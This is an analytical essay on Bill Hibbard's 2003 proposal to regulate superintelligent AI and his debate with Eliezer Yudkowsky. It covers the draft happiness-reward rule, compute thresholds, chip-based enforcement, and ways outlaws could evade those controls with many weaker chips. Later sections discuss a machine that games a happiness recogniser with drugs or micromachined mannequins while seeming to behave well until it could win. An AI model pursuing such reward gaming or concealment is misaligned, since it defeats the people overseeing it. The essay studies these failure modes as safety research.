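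The reader's point about funding is weak, since investors often support companies because they expect to receive the profits themselves. The point about a small share is stronger, but only if the machine's resources are enormous and its owners are mildly generous. Hibbard wanted equality as well as survival, so a world in which almost everyone lived on a 0.001% share would not have satisfied him.

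### Three objections to regulation

Hibbard called regulation the best of the bad alternatives and answered several objections to it. One was that rules would hinder the projects that obeyed them, so an outlaw would build the first superintelligence. He replied that having to hide their large computers, network connections and talented staff would hinder outlaws too. He also argued that major corporations would cooperate if the government enforced the law aggressively, and that the government could help them with its own experts.

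He also thought the United States might start its own project to build safe AI, on the model of the Manhattan Project. The federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion a year, including $0.4 trillion for defence. Once the public was alarmed, he found it easy to imagine a project with a budget on that scale, which no outlaw could match.

This reply is in some tension with his case against a ban, in which he assumed that outlaws would find it increasingly easy to hide. The two are consistent if lawful projects build superintelligence while it still needs enormous resources. If it first becomes possible on cheap computers, outlaws will no longer be held back by their main handicap, a lack of those resources.

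Another objection was that an outlaw project might strike first, using AI to make "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that destroys the world. Hibbard admitted this was possible, but pointed out that someone might launch such an attack, or one with engineered microbes, even without AI. He judged that the probability of unsafe AI without regulation was greater than the amount by which regulation would raise the probability of an attack.

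That is not quite the right comparison, because regulation might fail to make AI safe.

Illustration 3: an outlaw attack. Let *u* be the probability of unsafe AI without regulation, *r* the probability with it, and *a* the extra probability of an attack because of regulation. Ignoring any overlap between the two disasters, regulation reduces the total risk only if

*u* − *r* > *a*.

Suppose that *u* is 0.99 and *a* is 0.05. If regulation cuts the probability of unsafe AI to 0.60, the total risk falls by 0.34. If it cuts that probability only to 0.97, the total risk rises by 0.03. Hibbard compared *u* with *a*, so he would have favoured regulation in both cases.

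Three days later Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he argued for regulation because AI was very likely to be unsafe without it, not because he was confident he knew how to regulate it. But however dangerous unregulated AI may be, a law is worth its risks only if it works well enough.

A third objection was that some countries might not regulate, which Hibbard called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the world would be more cooperative by the time of the singularity, since non-democracies were gradually disappearing and democracies were learning to work together. He also thought that democracies might build a safe superintelligence first because they were richer.

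So far, the distribution of computers supports this second hope. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American owners. But China is still not a democracy, and a country with fewer computers might catch up through better algorithms.

If unregulated AI is almost certain to be unsafe, then an American company that builds the first superintelligence without regulation is dangerous too. Hibbard's hope therefore requires a democracy to be first and to have an effective law by then. Fear of a foreign rival could make such a law harder to pass.

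### Research money, treaties and a public movement

In 2005 Hibbard proposed public funding for research and development alongside regulation, to help law-abiding projects outcompete outlaws. He wanted international treaties to extend both the regulation and the benefits of intelligent machines to the whole world. He suggested that the treaties against chemical and biological weapons could serve as precedents for a ban on intelligent weapons. Muehlhauser later warned that if governments treated superintelligence itself as a weapon of mass destruction, they might start an arms race to build it.

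Hibbard thought regulation would depend on public interest, because voters decide policy on the issues they care about and lobbyists usually decide the rest. He therefore called for public education and a broad movement modelled on the campaigns for environmental protection and consumer safety, and on those to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The movement would have to take a position between people who wanted to ban the machines and people who wanted no regulation. The latter included libertarian transhumanists, who hoped to improve human beings through technology and saw regulation as a violation of their rights.

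The movement would also have to watch the investors. Hibbard thought the largest investments in AI in 2005 came from people who wanted an advantage in financial markets or wanted machines to replace soldiers. He considered these motives relatively innocent for the time being, and wanted campaigners to demand regulation when the machines reached human intelligence.

Hibbard thought Social Security could bring the subject into US politics sooner. The system's trustees plan 75 years ahead, and they expected annual productivity growth to fall from 2.8% to 1.6% by 2013 and stay there until 2079. One proposal for improving the system's finances was to raise the retirement age. If machines took over all work during that period, productivity would soar instead, and Hibbard cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that the retirement age should gradually fall to birth. Nobody had raised machine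 intelligence in the Social Security debate. Hibbard suspected that politicians either feared ridicule for bringing up science fiction or did not believe in such a future.

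## The rule Hibbard drafted in May 2003 and how it was to be enforced

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to propose one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that Hibbard believed would make a safe singularity more likely if the government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said that no one who wanted to regulate AI had yet met this challenge. He had predicted in *Creating Friendly AI* that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", as Hibbard had pointed out in his first critique.

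The last condition makes the challenge harder, because a rule that would be excellent if everyone obeyed it might still do harm if the government only tried to enforce it. For example, only the careful developers might comply.

Hibbard answered on 29 May with a rule one sentence long, two definitions and a much longer discussion of enforcement.

### The rule

The rule applies to any artifact that learns and can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second. Such an artifact must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value.

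Hibbard defined "learning" to mean that a system's responses to inputs change over time. He defined "human happiness" as the output of a program, like the one in his 2001 column, that experts in human behaviour would train to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

If a bank had a large learning machine that traded shares and was rewarded for profit, the rule would require the bank to reward it for human happiness instead. The machine could keep trading only if it had learned that trading makes people happier.

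Hibbard expected a real regulation to be much longer, after many experts had worked on it. Courts would settle disputes about it in the usual way, with lawyers for both sides and expert witnesses.

### The threshold

Hibbard wanted *N* to be high enough to exempt large programs that are not intelligent, such as weather forecasts, but low enough to cover any machine significantly more intelligent than a human. He guessed 10¹⁵ (1,000 trillion), which he said was based on the opinions of various experts, but he did not name them or show a calculation. Hibbard (2003) put the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) in the human brain at 100 trillion in *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?*, published in *Computer Graphics*, so *N* allows ten operations a second for each synapse.

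Most weather models do not learn, so the rule would not apply to them however fast they ran. Hibbard also allowed for "mundane" learning programs that need more than *N* operations per second but are in no danger of becoming intelligent. One example might be a program that learns to spot stolen credit cards among billions of payments. Its owner could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how the owner was using it.

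In 2003 the rule would probably not have applied to anyone. Hibbard linked to a photograph of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer built for climate models, as an example of the kind of facility where he expected machine intelligence to appear. *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*, a page from the supercomputer-ranking project TOP500, lists it as the fastest in the world throughout that period. JAMSTEC's *System Configuration*, a page from the marine science agency that ran the machine, lists 5,120 processors, each capable of 8 billion operations a second. Together they could do about 4×10¹³ operations a second, or one twenty-fifth of *N*.

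This suited Hibbard, who had said in his message of 26 May that regulation would be counter-productive while nothing approached real intelligence, and that it would not interfere with research until some project made a breakthrough. A high threshold would have much the same effect if the breakthrough needed a very fast computer.

*N* is a speed, however, so it would limit how fast an unregulated machine could think but not necessarily how much it could learn. If a machine running at *N* needed a month to learn something, a machine with a tenth of its speed could learn it in ten months without coming under the rule.

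The draft also does not specify how to measure speed. The Earth Simulator's theoretical maximum was about 41 trillion operations a second, but it reached about 36 trillion in the standard test. Lawyers could dispute whether the rule applied to a machine that reached *N* only in theory.

### What the wording left open

The same day, Yudkowsky replied that a machine built to Hibbard's definition of happiness would kill everyone. But even officials who thought the design was safe would have had trouble applying the rule as Hibbard worded it.

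One difficulty is the word "initial", which leaves room for the further values that Hibbard expected a machine to develop through learning, as a baby does. In a clarification on 30 May, he gave freedom and a meaningful vocation as examples of what the machine would come to associate with happiness.

The draft does not specify when the initial period ends or who may change the machine's values afterwards. A bank could start its machine with human happiness as a value and add profit the next day. Hibbard surely did not intend this, and a longer rule could forbid it. Even then, inspectors who found the machine pursuing money would have to work out whether it had learned that money helps to make people happy or whether the bank had told it to make money.

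On 16 May Hibbard accepted that machines designing other machines might give them slightly different values, and that nobody could absolutely guarantee that those values would stay in human interests. He relied on the first machine's motives, because he thought a machine that depended on human happiness would have no reason to build one that did not. The rule would apply to successors, since they are artifacts too, but Hibbard meant enforcement to end at the singularity, when machines would be designing their successors fastest.

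The word "only" raises a different problem because, read literally, it prohibits rewards that Hibbard himself proposed. In 2001 he suggested rewarding a machine for people's health and wealth as well as their happiness, and in 2004 he proposed rewarding its learning processes for accurate prediction. A court might decide that a reward for accuracy does not count, since the machine's behaviour towards people would still depend on happiness alone, but the draft does not make that distinction.

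Hibbard also did not specify whose happiness the machine must value. He wanted machines to love everyone, but a corporation could train its machine to recognise and reward only its shareholders' happiness and claim to have complied, since shareholders are human. The draft does not say how to weigh future happiness against present happiness either, so the machine could give people pleasure today that makes them miserable next year.

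The definition of learning is both too broad and too narrow. A bank's computer answers the same question about a customer's balance differently after each deposit, so its responses to inputs change over time. If it were fast enough, it would need an exemption. But a company could let a machine learn for a year, stop it from learning and then put it to work. The rule would cover the machine during that year, but arguably not afterward, when its responses no longer change.

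Hibbard had already answered the objection that some designs do not use reinforcement values. On 26 May he wrote that intelligence is fundamentally learning to satisfy some values, even in designs that look little like reinforcement learning. If he was right, every intelligent machine has values that the law could regulate, but inspectors might have to find them in a machine whose designers said it had none.

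A longer rule could settle several of these points. For example, it could require equal concern for everyone and forbid owners from adding other rewards later. Finding out what a machine actually values is a harder problem, and better drafting would not help with it.

### Two schemes of enforcement

Hibbard described two schemes from what he called a spectrum of possible approaches.

Under the strict scheme, only the government could develop non-mundane learning machines capable of *N* operations per second. Hibbard compared this to nuclear weapons, which only the government may build, although contractors help. The government's project could employ people from private corporations and develop several competing designs, as the Manhattan Project did with its two types of atomic bomb, Fat Man and Little Boy. Hibbard thought the government project's huge resources would also attract talented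 designers who might otherwise join an outlaw project.

The less strict scheme would keep the government project but license others as well. Each licensed project would have inspectors in its design team, and the designers would have to convince them that the machine complied.

In both schemes, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design, including the government's own. This gives some protection against a government that wants a machine for its own purposes, but the protection is limited because Hibbard did not say what would happen if the reviewers rejected a government design.

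On 10 May, Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard was assuming government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard replied on 26 May that the burden of proof would be on the designers, who would have to satisfy the regulators as the makers of other dangerous technologies do, and that many of the regulators would be very smart. He also said that if some designers refused to cooperate, others just as good would take their place.

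Putting the burden on designers lets inspectors refuse to approve a design they cannot understand. But they would still approve a dangerous machine if its designers had convinced themselves and the inspectors that it was safe.

Hibbard thought the inspectors' limited understanding would hold back the machines only temporarily. Once safe machines existed, he expected people to trust them to design more intelligent ones and to check the safety of each other's designs. The inspectors' decisions about the first machines would therefore matter most.

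Even the looser scheme would not have let the Singularity Institute build a Friendly AI above the threshold. The Institute could have applied for a licence, but a Friendly AI would not have had human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value.

### How the government would find illegal projects

Someone building a superintelligent machine illegally would not apply for a licence, so Hibbard proposed watching for large computers and expert designers. He began with computer chips because, although anyone can buy them, only a few factories make them, so the government could control what goes into them.

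The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), a group of companies, was already designing security hardware for personal computers. Hibbard believed that the group's purpose was to protect copyright. He proposed putting very similar hardware into every chip above a certain power. The chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a tightly coupled problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. In a tightly coupled problem, the chips constantly need each other's results. A weather model is an example, because the wind over one town depends on the air around it. By contrast, chips that draw separate frames of a cartoon can mostly work alone.

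The existing technology did much less than this. In *Trusted Computing*, an analysis for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schoen (2003) explained how the hardware would produce a certificate identifying the software on a computer. If someone altered the software, the certificate would change, so a remote computer could detect the alteration. But the certificate would not show whether the software was good or bad, and the design did not require the hardware to stop any program from running. Hibbard's chip would also have to detect the size of its cluster, recognise the kind of problem and shut itself down.

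Schoen's main complaint was that the design could treat a computer's owner as an attacker. A website's operator could block browsers they disliked, and users could no longer get in by disguising one browser as another. Hibbard's scheme would need to treat owners this way, because he considered the owners of large machines the danger. Schoen also warned that manufacturers might secretly build the hardware incorrectly, which would be a serious weakness in a system that relied on chip factories.

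Hibbard opposed TCPA, and told the mailing list so in the same paragraph in which he borrowed the idea. His column on TCPA compared it to putting a government chip in everyone's head, and argued that the only way to prevent all illegal copying was to control everything that people say and hear online. Opposing TCPA and borrowing from it are compatible if the dangers differ enough. In the column he objected to restricting free speech when only property was at stake, whereas he thought unsafe superintelligence would threaten everyone. But a chip that obeys inspectors gives power to whoever controls them, whatever the reason for installing it.

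A chip would need this device if its power reached *N*/*M*, where *M* was 1,000 or 10,000. This put the limit at 10¹² or 10¹¹ operations per second.

| | Operations per second | Compared with *N* |
|---|---|---|
| One Earth Simulator processor | 8×10⁹ | 1/125,000 |
| Chip limit if *M* is 10,000 | 10¹¹ | 1/10,000 |
| Chip limit if *M* is 1,000 | 10¹² | 1/1,000 |
| The whole Earth Simulator | 4×10¹³ | about 1/25 |
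| *N* | 10¹⁵ | 1 |

The government could also ban open sales of chips above the limit and supply them only to certified server centres that it inspected. Hibbard argued that people need computing power nearby mainly for pictures and sound, and that chips of 10¹² operations per second should be plenty for that. He expected most computing to move to central sites anyway. He admitted that the ban would distort the computer market somewhat.

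His estimate of what people need fits the higher limit. If *M* were 10,000, the limit would be 10¹¹, and the chips he described as plenty would be ten times too powerful for open sale.

Illustration 4: weaker chips. Suppose that *M* is 1,000, so the limit is 10¹², and that an outlaw buys chips with half that power. Two thousand of them reach *N*:

2,000 × (5 × 10¹¹) = 10¹⁵.

None of the chips is above the limit, so none contains the device and the outlaw can buy them all openly. With *M* at 10,000, the limit is 10¹¹ and the outlaw needs 20,000 chips of half that power. An illegal machine is possible with either value. A larger *M* makes it bigger and harder to hide, but also puts controls on more of the chips that ordinary people buy.

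Besides relying on chips, Hibbard thought the police could recruit informers, because an ambitious project like creating AI would involve many people who knew something about it. Outlaws take bribes, feud, and turn each other in. This would work only if the police were neither corrupt nor lazy, which was one reason he wanted an aggressive public movement to keep up the pressure. He also expected an outlaw project's large staff and use of resources to give it away.

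Hibbard wanted treaties to cover other countries. They would prohibit the military use of learning machines above *N* and set up bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate regulation and inspection.

All these methods are ways of finding people and computers. Hibbard relied on the review of a machine's design to find out whether it valued human happiness.

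### Temporary enforcement and the wild cards

Hibbard called enforcement "a hard problem", and he had no experience of regulation. He took some comfort from the fact that humans would only have to enforce the rule until the singularity. After that, enforcement would become the responsibility of the superintelligent machines, which he hoped would be safe. But a single serious failure before then might be enough to put an unsafe machine in charge.

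He also listed three "wild cards" that could upset his plan:

- A new technology, such as quantum computing, might let anyone with $100 million build devices capable of 10³⁰ operations per second. That is a million billion times *N*, and an outlaw would no longer need an enormous facility.
- Novamente, Goertzel's AI project, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. This is a ten-thousandth of *N*, so the rule would not apply.
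- Saddam Hussein might use four truckloads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2 games consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

The last example exposes the same weakness as Illustration 4. A million consoles would reach *N* if each performed a billion operations a second, far below either chip limit. Informers or the size of the purchase might still reveal the project, but American police could not simply raid a site in Kazakhstan.

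Hibbard answered that no plan could meet every contingency. He said governments work hard to imagine what might happen in the matters they care about but usually fail to anticipate what does happen, so the strategy would have to adapt. He did not suggest how officials should revise *N* if someone built an intelligent machine well below it.

Hibbard also warned of violent conflict. If a machine grew quickly but did not eliminate governments at once, it might frighten the public and lead governments to react defensively, in what he called a "national security war over AI". He thought people naturally resist changes that others force on them, and he wanted the public to be informed and to consent before the machines arrived.

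## The Singularity Institute's position: the danger is error, and a law cannot prevent it

Yudkowsky rejected regulation two years before Hibbard drafted his rule. He gave his reasons in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001, section 4.2.1 in Hibbard's citation and 6.2.1 in a later edition), and added more on 10 May 2003, when he answered Hibbard's first critique. Hibbard feared what selfish owners would do with superintelligent machines on purpose. Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was of someone doing it by accident.

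### Why he expected a law to fail

A law requiring Friendly AI would have to specify how to build one. Yudkowsky expected a committee, or Congress, to pick whichever guidelines its members found most plausible. Every compulsory feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", in the spirit of Asimov's laws. His own design let the AI rewrite itself and treat its programmers' statements as evidence that might be mistaken. He thought people who imagined an AI wanting to dominate them would see those features as loopholes.

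Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could check compliance, even if the theory behind the law was right. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that a device able to copy itself should encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check that fairly easily. But Yudkowsky compared a law on Friendly AI to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which consists of self-contained parts. Programmers who understood the idea would try to do this anyway, and the others would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could apply objectively and that guaranteed a Friendly AI.

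Yudkowsky conceded that a review board that understood the subject no better than the average researcher could still do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on every other project, and he preferred to rely on the smartest researchers having the most advanced projects. He wanted any pressure on developers to be informal and to come from people free to judge how well a project was doing.

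However, Yudkowsky's own account of computing power weakens this reliance on the smartest researchers. He argued that faster computers make AI easier to build but do not make Friendliness easier to understand. As long as only exceptional researchers can build an AI, they may also be able to make it Friendly. With enough computing power, any good hacker might build one, and eventually someone might do so by accident. He guessed that if developers could evolve an AI by brute force, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

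That is a reason to limit the number of projects and the size of their computers, and the strict version of Hibbard's scheme would have done both. Yudkowsky thought such limits could not last. He believed that a world able to agree not to develop AI could more easily agree to end world hunger, and that a ban would give the advantage to countries and groups that ignored it. In 2001 the Institute followed a policy he called selective support, which meant choosing the technology one liked best and trying to speed it up. It came to support a treaty much later.

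### Nothing to fight over

Yudkowsky's reply of 10 May went further and denied that there was a conflict for politics to settle. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is very hard to give an AI values so that it does what its makers meant.
2. Anyone who can do this can give it any values, including values that fairly represent humanity.
3. Anyone who cannot do it will get a machine that does something else, and will probably die with everyone else.
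4. So people who fight over an AI's values are only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

On this view, a company that tries to build a machine to maximise its profits is dangerous because the company does not know what it is doing, and it would never collect the profits. Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that their owners might use brute force to create an AI they did not understand.

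Step 2 shows that a capable developer could be fair, but not that the developer would choose to be. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect that they would. He found it hard to believe that anyone able to master such a deep subject would use it for something "so small and mean". He also thought that such a person would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. He wrote that someone who deeply understood the game could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation.

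But each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can hurt the other, whereas the owner of the only superintelligence would have little to fear from the public, so understanding the game would not give that owner a reason to share. The person who understood it might not even be the owner, since Hibbard expected wealthy organizations to buy or seize researchers' ideas. Yudkowsky answered this only for himself, saying that the Institute was a non-profit and that he was not for sale at any price.

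The following year he was less sure that there was nothing to fight over. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined that the only projects left were run by cautious people who feared their own mistakes and did not want to take over the world. He asked whether they would still have anything to fight over and answered, "I honestly don't know." He also accepted that the programmers' choices would hugely affect the future, whether they liked it or not.

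### The unwilling developer

Hibbard wanted a law to coerce owners who did not want to build safe machines. Yudkowsky thought this was hopeless because safety depended on what the builders understood. He said no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch. He allowed that rules simple enough for anyone to follow safely might exist in theory, perhaps if they came from after the singularity, but he could not write them.

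He said he would be astonished if he could teach his method even to people who cooperated wholeheartedly and gave it a lot of time. He wrote that there was "not a chance" of enforcing it on a developer who opposed it.

This is a strong objection to a law that compels developers to build something, as Hibbard's did, but a weaker one to a law that stops them. A medical board cannot make a bad surgeon good, but it can take away his licence. Hibbard's inspectors could similarly have refused approval. They would have had less evidence than a medical board, though, because a board can check how many of a surgeon's patients died, whereas nobody had yet built a superintelligence whose record the inspectors could examine.

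### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard's politics depended on a different model of AI. He attributed six assumptions to Hibbard and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered each one the next day.

| What Yudkowsky said Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence involves understanding the long-term effects of behaviour. |
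| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has access to much the same kind of AI. | Power depends on computers and on efficient algorithms. Powerful organizations will get hold of the essential algorithms. |
| No AI will rapidly improve itself, and there will be no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. | "Where did this come from?" His book discussed the training of young AIs and the evolution of AI. |
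| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | The public expects them to do this for nuclear energy. It will not be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and the conflict of interest over them matters more than the builders' competence. | Some organizations will want profit or military victory, and machines with those values may do great harm to other people. |

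Yudkowsky was right that Hibbard relied on inspectors, as the draft rule later that month confirmed. He was also mostly fair about Hibbard's assumption on computing power. Hibbard expected the best ideas to spread among wealthy organizations, so the size of their computers would largely determine whose machine was strongest.

Yudkowsky was wrong that Hibbard ruled out self-improvement, because Hibbard understood the singularity as machines designing better machines. They did disagree about how long this would take, but Hibbard did not address speed until he answered Goertzel on 26 May. It was also unfair to say that Hibbard saw AIs as mere tools, since he expected them to have motives and form attachments. But he expected those motives to be their owners' unless the law intervened.

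The claim that Hibbard thought AI morality was easy exaggerated his actual assumption, which was that people could give a machine the goals they intended. He feared that a machine built for profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, but this could happen only if the owners succeeded in making it pursue profit as they understood the word. He also believed that the public could make such a machine pursue human happiness instead. When he replied that he had never called the problem easy, he did not explain why either attempt would succeed.

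Hibbard also only partly answered the last assumption. He explained why owners' interests would conflict with the public's, but not why this conflict mattered more than whether the builders were competent.

Illustration 5: fairness and competence. Suppose the public scores a machine that serves everyone at 100, one that serves only its owner at 20, and one that goes wrong and kills everyone at 0. Let *p* be the probability that a machine does what its makers intended. A law that makes a selfish owner choose fair values is worth

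*p* × (100 − 20) = 80*p*.

If *p* is 0.01, the law is worth 0.8. If a more competent team raises *p* to 0.10 while the owner stays selfish, the public gains 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so competence matters more. If *p* is 0.90, the law is worth 72, while a team that raises *p* to 0.99 adds only 1.8. Yudkowsky expected almost everyone who tried to build such a machine to fail, so he had good reason to put competence first. Hibbard's priorities make sense if owners usually get the machine they want.

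Yudkowsky acknowledged that his argument did not cover every kind of AI. He said he might treat the matter as "ordinary politics" if powerful organizations owned programs that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves, and if officials could understand the choices involved.

### Moral improvement instead of fixed values

Yudkowsky did not want anyone's present values to govern the future, including his own. He pointed out that the United States had denied the vote to women and black people at the start of the twentieth century, and thought that people in 2003 would almost certainly look like barbarians to their descendants. An AI that preserved the morality of 2003 would also preserve that morality's mistakes. He wanted to give the AI the human ability to recognise moral failure and improve.

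In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political parties both want fewer car accidents but fight over which side of the road is safer to drive on. Programmers from one party might tell an AI always to direct cars to the right. If the AI understood why they wanted this, it could find out which side was safer and correct them. Yudkowsky's ideal was an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If someone later wrote a better book than his, the AI would redesign itself to match it.

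Real moral disputes are harder, because the two sides often want different things. Yudkowsky said he invented the planet because he could not think of any interesting issue that people had argued entirely in terms of results.

Hibbard also wanted the machine to change as people changed, and he thought linking its values to human happiness would achieve this. If people came to enjoy new things, it would provide them. But if people decided that knowing the truth mattered more than being happy, the machine would still value truth only so far as it made them happy. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could adapt to that sort of change too.

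### Where a machine's values come from

Schoon defended Yudkowsky's approach by warning that "Value Hackers" might corrupt an AI's values if a programmer simply gave them to it. He argued that an AI that understood where its values came from could work them out again from what it knew about people and the world. It would need to do this as it changed itself, because it would eventually be better at designing minds than any human. Schoon also asked why Hibbard's simple reward would develop in the right way and for the right reasons. He feared an invasion of tiny machines that kept everyone blissful by altering their brain chemistry.

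Hibbard replied that drugs do not make people happy in the long term, and that an intelligent machine would learn this. His main answer was that values can only be derived from other values. He argued that a machine cannot choose between two systems of values without a standard for comparing them, and that understanding the world does not supply that standard. When Schoon asked for values that were "right" or "good", he was relying on a standard he had not stated.

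Suppose a nurse is told to keep a patient's window shut. She knows the rule is meant to keep out the cold, so she opens the window on a hot day. As Schoon would expect, she is safer than a nurse who knows only the rule. But she opens the window because she cares about the patient's comfort, and knowing the temperature did not make her care.

Hibbard was right about this, and his point also weakens Schoon's argument about hackers. If someone corrupts the values from which a machine derives all the others, the machine will derive bad values again. Yudkowsky accepted a similar point in 2004, when he wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that programmers would have to supply a starting point.

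Hibbard went too far, however, when he treated the machine's deep understanding of values as a matter for the theory of intelligence rather than the theory of safety. Under the Institute's guidelines, an AI would examine the process that had created it and judge which parts were valid. Hibbard said that any sufficiently intelligent mind would do this anyway. But a machine might discover that its goal came from a typing error and keep the goal, just as people who know why evolution gave them a taste for sugar still like sugar. To make it correct the error, its designers would have to give it a reason to care what they had meant, and by Hibbard's own argument that reason would have to be a value.

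### The undefined words in the guidelines

In his critique of 9 May, Hibbard also objected to the guidelines themselves, which had the AI learn its own *supergoal*, the goal from which it derives all the others. He said they used the words "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and left their meaning to the programmers or the AI. He thought wealthy organizations would choose whatever definitions suited them. A tobacco company, for instance, could decide that its machine's concern for smokers was "mistaken".

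He found a similar gap in the longer document. Its definition of friendliness required the AI to know most humans well enough to separate what they had in common from their individual personalities, and to build an unselfish morality from the common part. Only a superintelligence could do that, so Hibbard asked what values would guide the AI until it became one. The document again left this to the programmers.

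Yudkowsky conceded that the theory was incomplete and set out what it lacked. A complete theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information from the AI's senses, and computations the AI knew how to perform. It would also have to specify how to teach the AI. He did not want a young AI to act in the world at all, but if it had to, he would rather it did what the programmer said, perhaps with a power of veto.

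Hibbard was right about the gaps in the theory, but he overstated the danger of a loophole in the guidelines. Yudkowsky had not written them to bind anyone against their will, so a selfish owner could ignore them without needing a loophole. Their vague wording would matter more if a government made them law, which Yudkowsky opposed. Hibbard's own rule was also vague about whose happiness counted.

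They also argued about *Bayesian reasoning*, which means revising the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. Hibbard said Bayesian reasoning was not enough to produce intelligence, which also needed sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky answered that both emerge from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard replied that learning came first in the evolution of brains. These claims are compatible, since Yudkowsky's is about what can be derived mathematically and Hibbard's is about history, and neither settles what values a machine should have.

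### Collective Volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 theory, Collective Volition, which he later called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, asked what people would want under better conditions. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition* is for box B. A very powerful program would similarly work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed. The theory was only a starting point, because people's combined wishes could replace it with something else.

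In December 2005 Hibbard praised the new theory for no longer relying on the undefined words. This was generous, because Yudkowsky had said he was describing what he wanted, not how to do it. Hibbard also thought the theory resembled his own plan to identify and pursue everyone's long-term happiness. But if a woman would want, after careful thought, to know that her husband was unfaithful, Yudkowsky's program would respect her wish, while Hibbard's machine might keep the secret if she would be happier not knowing.

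Two of Hibbard's other objections were mistaken. He said the theory assumed a final state of human history, but Yudkowsky had designed the program to be replaceable. He also cited Gödel's theorem against the Institute's plan to prove that an AI's main goal would never change. The theorem shows that a consistent mathematical system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove every true statement, but it does not show that the statement about the AI's goal would be one of the unprovable ones.

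Hibbard made a stronger point when he asked what values would guide the program while it was still developing. He had asked the same thing about the earlier theory, and Yudkowsky had still not specified how to teach the program.

Hibbard also doubted that people's wishes would ever converge on a single answer. Yudkowsky had already acknowledged this possibility, and he wanted the program to fail visibly and safely if the wishes conflicted too much. He would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts with different versions, but he thought they should rethink their whole strategy before the second. Hibbard pointed out that shutting the program down would not prevent anyone else, including the careless developers whom Yudkowsky feared most, from building a superintelligence by another method.

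## Would a machine trained to recognise happiness pursue what its makers meant?

### Drugs and mannequins

Hibbard's draft rule relied on a trained program to recognise human happiness. Hibbard posted the rule on 29 May 2003, and the same day Yudkowsky named two ways to satisfy the program without doing anyone any good. One was "euphoride", which, judging by its name, is a drug that makes people euphoric. The other was to build "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

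If the machine earns a point for every happy face, the 8 billion people now alive can give it at most 8 billion points. A quintillion (10¹⁸) smiling mannequins would give it 125 million times as many.

Yudkowsky expected no warning of this failure, which he called "a nice, invisible, silent kill." While the machine was too weak to replace people with mannequins, it could get happy faces only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Even once it was strong enough to try, it would keep pleasing people until it calculated that it would win.

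Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a tight loop of stimulus and response, which had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent machine, he argued, would have a simulation model of the world. It would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, enough to eat and good friends, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. He gave himself as an example. He loved something simple, the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

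The obvious explanation is that Hibbard loved his wife, and valued the sound because it told him that she was happy. If he had valued only the sound, a good recording would have done just as well, and a better model of the world would have helped him realise this. A simulation model only predicts results, and something else has to determine which count as good. The rule, as worded, counts a high output from the program as good. A machine that planned far ahead would therefore be more likely to think of mannequins than one that could only react to the nearest face.

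Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky could use this argument against any "grounded" definition of values, meaning one tied to things a machine can observe. He was right, since a powerful enough machine could probably fake any observable sign of happiness. He thought the Institute had left its own goal undefined to avoid this problem. But if every grounded definition has the problem, Hibbard's does too, and safe AI is harder to build.

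Yudkowsky and Hibbard ended their exchange no closer to agreement. Yudkowsky said that if he were in the habit of passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design because it was always fatal. Hibbard answered that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe only by making it unintelligent.

### The tank story and the smiley faces

Three years later, Yudkowsky included the objection in his draft chapter for Bostrom's book. The chapter came out in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of what he called a technical failure, in which a program does exactly what its code specifies but the programmers have misunderstood their own code. He then told a story about the US Army.

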